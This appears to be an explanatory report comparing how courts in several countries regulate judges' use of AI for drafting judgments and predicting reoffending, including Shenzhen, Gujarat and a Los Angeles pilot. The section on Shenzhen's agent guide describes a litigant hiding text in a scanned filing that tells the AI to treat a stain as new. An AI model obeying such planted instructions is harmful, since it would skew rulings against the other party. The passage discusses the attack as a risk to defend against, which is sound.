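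Neither South African ruling compares AI with a judge's clerk. Opperman did not mention clerks, and the 2002 court found that evidence about American judges' clerks had "served no purpose". Milo himself, now a partner at Webber Wentzel, connected the two cases. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (2026), he accepts AI for research, editing and possibly drafting support, but not as a substitute for the judge's own consideration.

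Under the 2002 test, an AI draft is acceptable if the judge decides the case, tells the model why, and rewrites the draft as thoroughly as Reynolds did, because she has then exercised her own judgment. But few judges would have the time, and courts adopt AI drafting largely to avoid spending 15 hours on a text. Despite those hours, the award wrongly stated that neither side relied on one of the contract's conditions. The court called this mistake "cardinal" but did not treat it as misconduct.

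The court could also find out how Reynolds had worked, because he gave a sworn account and his bill showed his hours. Judges normally provide neither, so a court has to rely on signs of AI use in the text. Milo reports that Quebec's Superior Court set aside an arbitrator's award because invented precedents showed that he had effectively delegated the decision to AI.

Consent is another difference. The parties had agreed to Reynolds having an assistant and to the assistant's hourly rate, whereas litigants don't choose their judge or the judge's software. This probably matters less than it seems, since nobody asks litigants to approve a judge's clerks either.

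A more important difference is the number of cases affected. Milo could influence one award. If every judge in a country drafts with the same model, any slight tendency it has to favour landlords will affect tenancy cases nationwide. Clerks have biases too, but these vary from clerk to clerk, and a clerk who sat through the hearing can tell the judge what the draft leaves out.

### Writing as part of deciding

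Some judges think they have not finished deciding a case until they have written the reasons. Opperman quotes South Africa's Constitutional Court, which called giving reasons "a discipline which curbs arbitrary judicial decisions". Having an AI system write the draft would remove that discipline even if the system were perfect.

The Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, once gave a different explanation: its earlier guidelines stated that it did not use AI to prepare reasons because AI "does not engage in a reasoning process", according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*. This claim about the technology becomes harder to defend as models get better at applying law to facts. The argument about discipline avoids this problem because it depends on whether the judge has reasoned. If anything, better models strengthen it, since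 a judge with a good draft has less need to think.

However, judges can decide a case properly without writing anything, and on appeal courts this is normal. In *FJL v TGO*, Judge Mahosi agreed with the judgment that Judge Wright had written, and nobody supposes that Mahosi failed to decide the case.

The same case also shows what a judge may gain by writing the judgment personally. The law allowed the order to take effect during the appeal only in "exceptional circumstances". Wright thought a common kind of dispute could qualify if it was important enough to the children. Opperman wanted the same outcome, but after going through the precedents she concluded that Wright's reading conflicted with a higher court's. She instead upheld the order because the father had engineered the crisis. If she had been reviewing a draft that reached her preferred outcome, she might have signed it without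 looking further. That would have made little difference to this family, but it could have affected later cases, because courts rely on a judgment's reasons as well as its result.

### Suppliers and court administrators

A judge is supposed to be free from outside pressure, but whoever controls the drafting software can influence thousands of judgments without contacting a single judge. Suppose a company updates its model, and its drafts in eviction cases begin to put less weight on a tenant's illness. The new drafts may be as legally correct as the old ones, since the law often leaves room for more than one answer, but no judge or parliament chose the change.

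The Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), which governs AI in most of Brazil's courts, lists excessive risk to judges' independence among the reasons for its prohibitions. It bans any system that makes users rely absolutely on a proposed result, with no way to change it. South Africa's judges resolved at their 2026 conference to keep ownership and control of the AI their courts develop, buy and use. They also want the training data to reflect the constitution's values.

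As defenders can point out, judges already depend on commercial publishers, whose editors choose which cases to report and how to summarise them. But a search usually returns many cases for the judge to choose from, while a drafting system offers one finished text.

Courts can avoid depending on a supplier by building their own system, but the court administration then gains the supplier's influence. In the Indian state of Kerala, for example, district judges may use only tools that the High Court or the Supreme Court has approved, and courts must record each use and how the output was verified, according to Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*. These rules protect confidential files and make secret use riskier, but they also give the High Court, which supervises those judges, a detailed picture of how they work.

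### Who answers for a mistake

Nobody can discipline software or remove it from office for misconduct, so Opperman argues that outsourcing judges' reasoning to it would undermine their accountability. The standard reply is to hold whoever signs the text responsible for all of it. Gujarat's policy does this explicitly. A judge can't blame the AI for an error, and any breach of the policy counts as misconduct.

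This gives judges a good reason to check drafts, provided that somebody enforces it. Opperman had trouble deciding who should investigate the acting judge. South Africa's constitution has no procedure for removing acting judges, and the easy response to misconduct, declining to reappoint them, leaves no public finding. She sent her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers, because the acting judge had remained a lawyer throughout his appointment and the council would still have power over him after it ended.

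Disciplining the judge doesn't help the losing party, and courts disagree about what remedy that party should get. Opperman quotes a 2 July 2026 ruling by India's Supreme Court, *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd*, which held that a judgment relying on hallucinated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law" and that an appeal court must set it aside even if the false material made no difference to the result. By contrast, the highest court in Chubut held in Payalef's case that a breach of the AI rules does not automatically invalidate a judgment.

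Opperman reconsidered the order herself using real precedents and reached the same result. This seems the fairest approach where the higher court has everything it needs. Under the Indian rule, the children's mother would have lost a valid order because of someone else's carelessness, and the dispute over their school would have started again. The Indian rule gives judges a stronger incentive to check their citations, but most of the harm falls on the party who was in the right.

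### Small claims

Courts are most likely to try AI first on small, repetitive cases. The objection is that people with small claims would get a lesser form of justice, while people with large ones kept a human judge. Section 34 of South Africa's constitution makes no exception for small claims, since it protects "everyone" and covers "any dispute" that a court can resolve by applying the law.

The size of a claim is also a poor guide to how much human judgment it needs. *The Use of AI in Canadian Courts* argues that judges often have to weigh information with human, emotional qualities and consider the wider effects of their rulings. A bank's claim for €12 million may depend on a date, while a tenant's claim for a €1,200 deposit may depend on whether the landlord bullied her into signing an inventory.

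The best argument for allowing AI is that a person with a small claim may otherwise wait years or give up. Arbitration offers one possible model. Milo describes a service that the American Arbitration Association launched in November 2025 for low-value construction disputes that need no witnesses. An AI system summarises each side's case, the parties check the summaries, and a human arbitrator reviews and completes the draft award.

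Two building companies can reasonably agree to this. Consent means less if a tenant has to accept the procedure to get a lease, or if a human judge is available only after a three-year wait. A court offering such a choice would have to keep both waits reasonably short, but the backlog that makes AI attractive prevents this.

### Bans on prediction

The rules follow these objections only loosely. Some forbid predicting what an offender will do but allow AI drafting, while others do the reverse.

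| | Predictive sentencing | AI-drafted judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Forecasts of reoffending forbidden | Allowed under supervision |
| France | Automated personality assessments forbidden as a basis | Not covered by the same rule |
| New South Wales | Covered only if generative AI is involved | Forbidden, including editing |
| Federal Court of Canada | Not without public consultation | Not without public consultation |
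| Kerala | Forbidden | Probably forbidden |
| Gujarat | Forbidden | Forbidden, with unclear exceptions |

Article 10(II) of the Brazilian resolution prohibits courts from developing or using AI that evaluates people's personality traits, characteristics or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending as part of the reasons for a decision. The ban covers groups as well as individuals. Age is a characteristic and burglary is behaviour, so it would cover almost everything in a COMPAS score. A court that finds it has been using such a system must shut the system down and record why.

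The ban leaves some gaps. Software like Malaysia's doesn't forecast what an offender will do, so Article 10(II) probably doesn't cover it. The resolution also binds only the judiciary. If a prison department calculated a score and included it in a report, a court would have to decide whether reading the report counted as using the system.

France's data-protection act, the *Loi Informatique et Libertés*, has contained a similar rule since 1978. It bars courts from basing any decision that involves assessing a person's behaviour on automated processing of personal data intended to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. Unlike the Brazilian ban, the rule isn't limited to predicting crime, so it could also cover a custody ruling that assesses how a parent behaves.

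Neither rule stops judges from making their own predictions. A Brazilian judge can still conclude from an offender's record and manner that he is dangerous, and nobody will measure how often the judge is wrong. If a published, well-tested score predicts better than the judge, the ban protects offenders from the score's unfair generalisations but leaves them exposed to the judge's less accurate ones.

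### Bans on drafting

The strictest wording on drafting is in the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Guidelines for New South Wales Judges*, which the Chief Justice issued in November 2024 for all courts in the Australian state. Under the guidelines, judges must not use generative AI to formulate reasons, to analyse evidence beforehand, or to edit or proofread, and "no part of a draft judgment" should go into such a program. Judges may use it for secondary legal research if they verify the results. The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still lists the guidelines as current court guidance.

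The guidelines don't mention risk scores. A traditional score involves no generated text, so a judge could read one without breaching the guidelines. The Chief Justice probably didn't mean to approve of prediction, since the guidelines are a response to chatbots.

A rule this broad is easy to follow, but it excludes uses that a judge can easily check. In August 2026, a South African judge had to decide whether a bank had credited a borrower's payments before repossessing his Mercedes. *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026) reports that the judge asked ChatGPT to match the payments to the bank's ledger, checked the result and disclosed this in the judgment. Anyone with the two documents can repeat the matching. New South Wales would forbid it as analysing evidence with generative AI. South Africa had no rule allowing or forbidding it, because its judiciary's AI policy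 was still a draft in October.

Victoria has since replaced its guidelines. When the Supreme Court of Victoria (2026) announced the new ones in May, Chief Justice Richard Niall described AI as "an aid to, not a replacement of, judicial decision-making". Almost every court that uses AI would accept that description, but few could have accepted the earlier claim that AI doesn't reason.

Canada's Federal Court, which mainly hears cases about federal matters such as immigration and patents, has instead promised to consult the public first. Under its *Interim Principles and Guidelines on the Court's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it will not use AI "and more specifically automated decision-making tools" in making judgments and orders without a public consultation. The promise covers the court's determination of the issues, as reflected in its reasons. It's less clear whether it covers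 a tool that only polishes sentences, since such a tool is AI but doesn't decide anything. The court could also go ahead even if most responses to the consultation were objections. Still, lawyers and litigants would learn of the change before it affected their cases. The Malaysian Bar Council complained that it had no such notice.

### Kerala and Gujarat

In July 2025, the High Court of Kerala adopted India's first policy of this kind, the *Policy Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in District Judiciary*, which is mandatory for district judges and their staff. Bar and Bench reports that they may not use AI "to arrive at any findings, reliefs, order or judgment under any circumstances". This rules out using an AI recommendation to choose a sentence. It is less clear whether judges may use AI for drafting, because a judge who has already decided and only wants help with the text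 is not using AI to arrive at the judgment.

The policy's explanation suggests that the court meant to ban drafting too. The reason it gives is that judges are fully responsible for the content of a judgment "or any part thereof". That responsibility doesn't justify a ban by itself, because judges in England are also responsible for everything they sign, and they may use AI.

Gujarat's High Court released its AI policy on 4 April 2026, according to National Herald's *Gujarat HC bars AI from judicial decision-making, drafting of orders and judgments*. Clause 8 prohibits using AI "directly or indirectly" for bail, sentencing, reasoning or final judgments. It also forbids anyone to "author, generate, or substantially compose" a judgment with AI, "even if subsequently reviewed by a judge". The policy thus rejects the main defence of AI drafting elsewhere, which is that a judge reviews the draft.

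Yet clause 7 of the text that TaxGuru reproduces lets judges use AI to improve the language, structure and clarity of a draft judgment, provided the legal analysis remains entirely their own. They may also use it to generate an outline, which they must fully review and rewrite.

Clauses 7 and 8 are hard to reconcile. Clause 8 applies "notwithstanding any other provision" and prohibits "judgment preparation", which would normally include preparing an outline. Read literally, clause 8 cancels the permission in clause 7. A court would probably try to give both clauses some effect by reading clause 8 as a ban on AI that affects the substance of a judgment, and clause 7 as permission to use AI for help with its form.

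That distinction doesn't work for outlines, because choosing the issues is part of deciding the case. In the deposit case, suppose the AI's outline has headings for the condition of the carpet and the cost of cleaning it, but none for the landlord's missed deadline. The judge could write every word herself and still overlook the argument that should have won the tenant the case. She could guard against this by listing the issues before she sees the outline, but then she would have already done most of the work of outlining.

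Language edits are safer than outlines because the judge can compare the edited version with her original, and ordinary software can highlight every change. Nothing shows her what an outline has left out. Language edits can still change a finding, though. If a judge writes that a witness "was unsure about the dates" and the software shortens this to "was unreliable", a doubt about one point becomes a reason to reject everything the witness said.

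Other parts of the policy limit the exception for editing. A draft judgment contains details of a pending case, which nobody may enter into a public AI tool, so the judge needs a private tool that the High Court has approved. Staff may not use AI even to correct an internal office note, which is odd when a judge may use it to edit a sentencing judgment, where a mistake could do far more harm.

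## Oversight model: the judge decides, then the AI drafts

Courts that allow AI drafting can still try to keep the AI out of the decision. In the decide-first model, the judge decides the outcome, and the AI then drafts the text that explains it. The judge in the deposit case would read the file, hear both sides, conclude that the tenant should get her €1,200 back, and enter that result before the software started writing.

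Having the judge decide before the AI drafts mainly guards against anchoring, since a proposed result can't influence a judge who hasn't seen one. It also limits the harm from automation bias. If a judge rules for a tenant and then signs the AI's draft without checking it, the judgment may contain an invented precedent, but the tenant still wins.

### Reasons for any result

Having AI draft the reasons after the judge decides has a drawback if judges discover some of their mistakes by writing. Suppose a judge who writes her own reasons initially reaches the wrong result in 10 of every 100 cases, but catches two of those mistakes because she can't justify them on paper. She issues eight wrong judgments, but may issue all ten if a model writes the reasons for her.

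A more accurate model wouldn't reduce that number, because the judge has already decided the result. In Posner and Saran's experiment, GPT-5 applied the law correctly more often than federal judges did, but a court that uses a model only to explain decisions doesn't benefit from that ability.

John Zhuang Liu, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong who studies AI in Chinese courts, also worries that AI drafting may make judges reflect less and reinforce their biases, because "it's pretty easy to direct the model to write anything you want" (HKU Bulletin, *Technology in the Courtroom*, 2025). A judge who leaned slightly towards the landlord may feel much surer after reading three fluent pages in the landlord's favour, though she has learned nothing new about the case.

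Revising the draft can partly replace the lost test. If the judge rules for the landlord and the draft wrongly states that he met the legal deadline for deductions, she may find the mistake when she checks the file, and then reconsider the result. But if the draft omits the deadline, nothing in it will prompt her to check.

How much the judge has decided before the model starts also matters. A judge who enters only "the tenant wins" leaves the model to choose the grounds. If she also enters her findings, for example that the stain was there when the tenant moved in and that the landlord missed the deadline, the model has much less to invent. But she has then done most of the thinking that writing the judgment would have required, so she saves less time.

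In either version, it is hard to ensure that the judge decides before seeing a draft. An undecided judge could enter a win for the tenant, read the draft, then enter a win for the landlord, read that draft, and sign whichever is more persuasive. The software's records would show a decision before each draft, even though the judge chose the outcome by comparing the drafts.

### Frankfurt's flights and Rotterdam's sentences

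These problems are smaller when the software can't write freely. Frauke, which a Frankfurt court has tested on air-passenger claims, uses earlier cases and rulings to prepare blocks of text. Judges rule first and then assemble the judgment from these blocks (News Arena India, *AI shouldn't be used to decide even 'simple' court cases*, 2026).

An LLM can write a justification for any result, but prepared blocks cover only some. If a judge rules for the airline on a ground that no block covers, she has to write the justification herself and may find that she can't.

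A court in Rotterdam has tried using AI to draft the reasons for criminal sentences, a less uniform task. Suppose the judges have settled on eighteen months for a burglary. A model could justify that sentence by citing the family asleep in the house, the burglar's earlier convictions or the need to protect the public, and each explanation would read well. Unless the judges tell the model what mattered most to them, the published reasons are a guess at their thinking, and the burglar would have to base his appeal on that guess.

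### Shenzhen's three steps

The best-documented decide-first system is in Shenzhen, a Chinese city of about 17 million people. Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, call its use there arguably the first time any court has systematically generated judgments with an LLM. They based their account on a case study of the court and found a pattern of three steps:

1. The judge makes an initial decision.
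2. The model generates reasoning to support that decision.
3. The judge revises the reasoning and issues the final judgment.

Liu and Li draw on behavioural research to argue that having AI draft the judgment after the judge has decided may amplify errors and biases by reinforcing what the judge already believes. Their experiment with real judges gave mixed results, so the danger is plausible but not established.

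Liu and Li expect judges to keep deciding before the AI drafts, however much AI advances, because judges, not machines, will remain accountable for judgments. That doesn't follow, since a judge can be just as accountable if she reads the AI's draft before making up her mind. Better models may make reading the draft first more tempting, because the draft would be more likely to reach the right result.

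The software launched in June 2024 and covers 85 procedures in civil, administrative and criminal cases. According to a briefing for Hong Kong's legislators, 立法會秘書處's *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* (2025), the drafting module works from key information the judge has confirmed and the result the judge has chosen. The system also flags apparent problems for the judge to resolve and records the process.

But drafting is only the system's last task. Before that, it checks new claims, helps the judge read the file and prepares an outline for the hearing. In 2024 it could also analyse the facts during a hearing, find precedents and generate reasoning for a judgment, according to Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*. A Shenzhen judge may therefore have read a good deal of AI text about the case before she makes her "initial" decision. That text can influence her without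 proposing a winner. For example, she may never ask about the landlord's deadline if the hearing outline leaves it out.

This early help is also useful. Fu Luqi, a senior judge, told reporters that the system had flagged inconsistencies in loan agreements and interest rates in a complicated case. She questioned the parties about them and resolved a long dispute in a single hearing. A court that kept all AI text from judges until they had decided would lose this benefit.

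### The judge decides, the agent executes

In 2026 the Shenzhen court and three research institutions issued a guide to using AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps. Its main rule translates as "the judge decides, the agent executes". *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (孟 and 刘, 2026) requires the judge to decide explicitly which evidence to accept, what the facts are, how the law applies and who wins. This is stricter than the pattern in Liu and Li's study, where the model supplies the reasoning for a decision the judge has given it.

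The guide also calls for technical barriers. The software should block requests for a suggested ruling or a "one-click" conclusion, and an agent that works through several steps must stop for a person's confirmation at each important decision. The guide warns specifically against simply telling the system to generate the judgment, because nobody could then see how it had found the facts or reasoned about the law. These barriers would make careless shortcuts harder, but a judge could still confirm every step without thinking.

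Someone could also hide instructions to the AI in the case file. For example, a landlord could submit a scanned letter with text, invisible to a human reader, telling the AI to treat the stain as new. In principle, the guide forbids feeding unprocessed court filings straight to an agent. Deciding first also gives some protection, unless the AI has already summarised the letter for the judge. If the AI reads the letter only when drafting, the hidden instruction comes too late to change the result.

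Liu is one of the guide's two named drafters and, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Prof. John Zhuang Liu*, founded a legal data group at one of the institutions behind the guide. He is therefore not a detached observer of the Shenzhen court, but his research on it is critical, so the connection doesn't seem to have made him lenient.

### Three cases a day

Shenzhen's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, up from 495 in 2024, according to court figures that Zheng (2026) reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*. The 2025 figure is about three cases per working day. The 2024 figure was already well above that year's national average of 354, which AsiaNews reports in *In Shenzhen, AI improves court performance by 50 per cent* (2026).

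The starting average is uncertain. In 2024, Newsgd reported an average of nearly 600 cases per judge, based on more than 700,000 cases a year and 1,173 judges. The two averages may be based on different ways of counting cases or judges. Measured from 600, the increase would be about a quarter rather than a half.

Faster drafting probably explains only part of the 50% increase. Newsgd reported that the system had cut the time to prepare a document from an hour to under five minutes. If a judge worked 2,000 hours in 2024 and handled 495 cases, she spent about four hours on each. Saving 55 minutes per case would let her handle about 640 cases a year, not 744. The estimate is rough, because some cases need several documents, clerks may have prepared many of them, and the system was already running for half of 2024. Still, it suggests that judges also saved time elsewhere, perhaps by reading files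 faster. They may have cut attention that the parties needed as well as wasted effort.

Two of the court's earlier results look more like measures of quality. According to the Hong Kong briefing, by March 2025, when the system had helped to draft 160,000 judgments, the average case closed 38 days sooner and the appeal rate had fallen by 24%. Shorter waits are good for nearly everyone, but the fall in appeals is harder to interpret. Losing parties may have appealed less because the judgments were better, or because the reasons were more convincing whether or not the result was right. The system also helps mediators, and settled disputes don't normally lead to appeals.

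In a fairer test, other judges would decide a random sample of the cases again from the files, without seeing the original judgments. If these judges disagreed with Shenzhen's AI-drafted judgments no more often than with its older ones, the court could reasonably claim that speed had not harmed quality.

China is expanding the system before anyone has published such a comparison. AsiaNews reports that it was running in 23 courts across 11 provinces by March 2026, and the Shenzhen court says dozens more cities will follow. AsiaNews doubts that other cities will get the same results, because most lack Shenzhen's technology companies and skilled staff, and there are no uniform national standards. Other courts may also copy the drafting tool without the guide's barriers, which would give them the speed without ensuring that the judge decides before the AI drafts.

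### What China's top court requires

No national rule requires Chinese judges to decide a case before AI drafts the judgment. The main text is the Supreme People's Court (最高人民法院) opinion *关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见*, issued on 8 December 2022. Under Article 5, AI may never replace a judge in deciding a case, however advanced the technology becomes. Its output is only for reference, and users may decline its help or stop using it at any time. Article 8 supports using AI to help draft and review legal documents.

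The opinion settles who is responsible but not when the judge sees the AI's text. A court could give its judges a complete draft, including a proposed result, before they had decided, and still obey both articles, because the draft would be for reference and the judge would still make the ruling.

The court's president, Zhang Jun, took the same position in a report to China's legislature on 9 March 2026. According to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026), Zhang said that work on AI-assisted trial systems must proceed steadily and prudently, that AI must remain "assistive", and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts* (Yoo, 2025) reports that Liu Guixiang, another judge of the court, had earlier warned of bias, lack of transparency and privacy leaks.

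Judges can also turn to AI to avoid bearing responsibility alone. Sprick argues in *AI for China's Courts* that a judge facing a politically sensitive case may take comfort in a system that seems to share responsibility for the answer. This could happen even when the judge decides first, if the judge chose the result that the AI could most easily draft reasons for.

The Supreme People's Court has had its own LLM, Faxin, since November 2024. Sprick reports that Faxin is marketed as having a "correct political orientation". If a judge decides that a city unlawfully demolished someone's house, a model with that orientation might give a missing signature as the reason and leave out the official's abuse of power. The homeowner would still win, but the judgment would be much less useful to her neighbours.

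### England and Wales

England and Wales also leaves the order of deciding and drafting to its judges, and is warier of AI reasoning. Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), judges are personally responsible for whatever is produced in their name and must always read the underlying documents. The guidance lists summarising and administrative work as potentially useful tasks for AI. It doesn't recommend AI for legal analysis, or for research that turns up material the judge can't verify independently. It doesn't include drafting judgments in either category.

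The guidance gives a weak reason for avoiding AI analysis when it says that current public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". Their analysis is often convincing, which is a problem when it is wrong. The same document lists text that seems highly persuasive but contains substantive errors as a sign of AI use. The guidance's reason, like Victoria's earlier claim that AI doesn't reason, gets harder to defend as models improve.

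The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's newer *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), issued on 9 October, avoids this weakness. It promises a "cautious but positive" approach in which AI supports judicial decisions without replacing them. No AI tool may decide who wins or "displace judicial reasoning, analysis or discretion", as quoted in Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026). The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every output.

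On a strict reading, the statement rules out the second of Shenzhen's three steps, in which the model generates reasoning for a decision the judge has already made. An English judge would have to work out the reasons as well as the result, and could then use AI to help express them. On a looser reading, a judge who edits and adopts the model's reasoning might say that it hadn't displaced her own. The statement sets no standard for how much editing would be enough.

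Outsiders would struggle to tell which reading judges follow, because under the 2025 guidance judges generally don't have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. The parties and an appeal court normally wouldn't learn whether the judge settled the reasons before the AI wrote the draft.

The judiciary has more control over the tools. Judges may use only approved ones, which must store data in the United Kingdom, protect it to business standards and have no access to the web, according to *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026). A central steering group oversees every pilot and new tool. Earlier pilots tested summaries, transcription, redaction, chronologies and document analysis, and examined how much human checking the output needed. Publishing those results would show how long it takes a judge to "review, verify and approve" the output.

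### Copilot in the immigration tribunals

The most extensive known use of AI by English judges is in the immigration tribunals. The tribunals had a record backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals when Eastern Eye described this use in *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. Judges there have been trained in a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot and are allowed to use it to prepare hearings and write decisions. The government checked the judges' secure versions of Copilot for data-protection risks, according to *Courts*, a justice minister's answer in Parliament (Sackman, 2025).

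Before a hearing, Copilot can outline the case, index and summarise the evidence, and build a timeline. It can also list the issues in dispute and use them to fill in a template for the decision. The judges must not use it for analysis. HM Courts and Tribunals Service, which runs the tribunals, describes a narrower purpose. It says the tool is mainly for transcribing decisions that judges dictate, and that AI plays no part in analysing or balancing the evidence.

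Dictation fits the decide-first model well because the software only replaces the typing. A judge who says aloud why she disbelieves a witness has to find the words herself, so she may still discover that she can't explain her view.

The list of issues fits this model much less well. Like the outlines that Gujarat's policy allows, it can lead a judge to overlook whatever it omits, such as a threat from an asylum seeker's cousin that only one witness mentions. The judge still has to read the underlying documents, but she will read them with the list in mind.

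Judges may also ask Copilot whether a decision deals fully with the evidence and submissions. This use is promising because the judge has already reasoned through the case, and the check is for omissions, which are the hardest errors to see. But Copilot compares the decision with summaries of this material. If the summary left out the cousin, the check will probably miss him too. Comparing the decision with the original documents would be safer, if the tool could handle the whole file.

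### Checking a finished judgment

Sir Colin Birss, the judiciary's lead judge for AI, has moved further away from AI drafting in his own work. In 2023 he became the first judge in the country known to have used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment. He said he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable text, and he took full personal responsibility for it. Relying on the judge's own knowledge in this way is a reasonable safeguard for a short passage on familiar law.

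By May 2026, Birss was uploading each finished judgment to the judiciary's secure chatbot and asking it to look for inconsistencies, according to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026). He said the chatbot isn't always right but often finds ways to make the text clearer. He knew of no judge who used AI to write whole judgments.

This order keeps the discipline of writing, and the AI may also test the judge's reasoning. If paragraph 12 accepts a witness's dates and paragraph 40 depends on rejecting them, the AI can flag the contradiction before the losing party does. The judge might then have to change the result as well as the wording. A court could also ask the AI for the strongest case against the judgment, since it can argue for any position. This improves judgments but does little to reduce a backlog, because it doesn't save the hours spent on the first draft.

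The government has more ambitious plans for the Crown Court. On 9 June 2026 the Ministry of Justice announced trials of AI assistants that would analyse case material and research the law. *UK government trials AI tools in courts to cut backlog* (Bicer, 2026) reports that judges would also get a tool to identify cases that are ready for trial and group similar hearings. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, the ministry promised "highly controlled" tests before any wider use and said that AI would play no role in judicial decisions. Andrew Thomas of the Criminal Bar Association replied that "the devil is always in the details" and asked for clear guidance.

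Choosing which cases are ready for trial is mostly administration, although a mistake could make a defendant in custody wait longer. Research is riskier because it comes before the decision. A judge deciding whether a jury may hear a confession will look for precedents first. If the AI assistant finds only those that favour the prosecution, the promise that AI plays no role in the decision won't protect the defendant.

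In focus groups that Joshua Rozenberg describes in the *Law Gazette*, one British judge recalled that a research tool had found the right case but summarised it as deciding the opposite, in language obviously taken from the case itself. That judge knew enough to notice the error, but others in the groups feared that judges who relied on AI summaries would lose the ability to read and understand the original documents.

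## Oversight model: the AI drafts, then the judge reviews

In the draft-first model, the AI drafts a proposed outcome or reasoning before the judge has decided, and the judge then reviews the draft. In the deposit case, a clerk would upload the file, and the software would summarise it, propose that the landlord keep the €1,200 and write five pages explaining why. The judge would start work only after that, and she could sign, edit or discard the draft.

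When the AI drafts a judgment before the judge has decided the case, the outcome depends on her review. If the draft overlooks a deadline that the landlord missed and the judge doesn't notice, the tenant loses a case he should have won. If the judge decides first and then fails to check the AI's text, she may publish an invented precedent, but the party she chose still wins.

### How much time a review can save

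Suppose a judge needs four hours to read a file, research the law and write a judgment. An AI can draft the judgment in a few minutes, but a full check takes her three hours, because she still has to read the file, look up the authorities and search for any that the draft left out. She saves one hour per case, so she can decide four cases in the time that three used to take. If her court reports that each judgment now takes an hour in total, its judges are probably skipping two hours of checking.

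Good software can shorten the check by linking every statement in the draft to the page of the file it came from. With those links, the judge might finish in two and a half hours. But they help her check only what the draft contains, so if the draft omits the tenant's sentence on page 40, no link will lead her to it.

The calculation changes when someone other than the judge already writes the first draft. Suppose a research attorney, a lawyer employed by the court, spends four hours on a draft and the judge reviews it in one. Replacing the attorney with software saves four hours of the attorney's time and none of the judge's. An hour may also no longer be enough for the judge's review, because it was enough only when a person she trusted had read the whole file.

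The draft-first model has an advantage over the decide-first model because it lets a court benefit from an AI that applies the law better than its judges do. Suppose judges working alone reach the wrong result in 8 of every 100 cases, and the AI's drafts are wrong in 4. Judges who signed every draft would halve the number of wrong results. Judges who corrected two of the four bad drafts but spoiled one good one would reduce it to three. A court can't assume such numbers, though, without testing the drafts on real files. And a judge who signs everything has stopped deciding cases, which Judge Opperman in South Africa considered a breach of the parties' rights however accurate the software was.

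### Los Angeles tests an AI clerk

The Superior Court of Los Angeles County is the largest trial court in the United States, with nearly 600 judicial officers and about 1.2 million new cases a year. In February 2026 it began testing Learned Hand, a tool for judges from a company of the same name. Six civil judges and their research attorneys have access, according to LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*. The contract costs about $314,000 and runs into early 2027.

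Learned Hand combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A judge uploads the case materials, and the software organises the record, researches the law, analyses the motion and drafts a ruling. It can imitate samples of the judge's writing. Judges in Los Angeles use it mainly for civil motions, such as requests for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) and for approval of class-action settlements.

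The drafts are tentative rulings. A California judge often publishes one before a hearing to tell the parties how she expects to decide, and they can then argue against it. This gives the draft-first model a check it would lack in most countries, because the losing side's lawyers have a strong incentive to find any invented cases before the ruling becomes final.

The Los Angeles Times article *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* describes two checks the court has added. Judges must "review and edit the draft" before they adopt it, and AI-assisted orders go through an independent review before publication. How much the second review adds depends on whether the reviewer reads the file or only the draft. The software also has a feature called Deep Verify, which compares each sentence of a draft order with the sources it cites. This should catch most invented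 quotations, but it can't detect that a draft left out the best argument.

Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, accepts that AI could save time on repetitive civil motions but objects to generated rulings. He told the Los Angeles Times that a law clerk's proposed result "greatly influences" a judge who has not yet taken a position, and he expects an AI's proposal to do the same. A judge outside the pilot, who spoke anonymously, made the same point about anchoring, where a judge uses the AI's tentative ruling as a reference point even when rejecting it.

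The court's spokesman, Rob Oftring, replied that judges have long had research attorneys and law clerks to summarise, research, analyse and help draft, and that this help doesn't displace the judge's independent role. This fails to answer Hochman, who had used law clerks as his example of the problem. The court's use of clerks shows only that the problem is older than AI. The reply works better against people who think any help with drafting is improper. A stronger answer would have been evidence that judges often reject the drafts, or a rule that they write down a provisional view before opening one.

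The parties may never find out that a judge used the tool. California's rules ask judges to consider disclosing their use of generative AI but don't require it. The court's own policy requires disclosure only when AI wrote an entire document. A judge who edits the draft, as required, therefore doesn't have to disclose the use of AI, because the edited draft is no longer entirely the AI's work.

### What the six judges do with it

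The court's descriptions of the pilot are hard to reconcile. In March 2026 its chief executive, David Slayton, said in a joint announcement with Learned Hand that AI use was limited to "administrative or research support", but the announcement also listed drafting assistance and analysis among what the judges would receive. Slayton later told reporters that the judges and their attorneys were mainly using the tool for research, summarising motions and help with tentative rulings. A court spokesperson told the same reporters that the tests used only motions judges had already decided, and that the court was "several months, if not years" from implementing such a tool.

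In June, Lawrence Riff, who supervises the court's civil judges, denied that judges were using generative AI to draft orders, according to Daily Journal's *LA Superior Court judges are testing AI. What does that mean?* (2026). In a letter published that September, *Los Angeles Superior Court* (2026), Riff describes the pilot as an evaluation of AI as a research tool.

These accounts are compatible if the judges have mostly had the software draft rulings on motions they had already decided, then compared the drafts with their own rulings. That would be a sensible first test, since a draft can't influence a ruling already made. But it would also mean that Los Angeles has not yet tried what Hochman objects to, which is a judge reading a proposed ruling before deciding. The contract allows tests on live cases, and the court refused to say whether litigants know when the tool is being tested on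 theirs.
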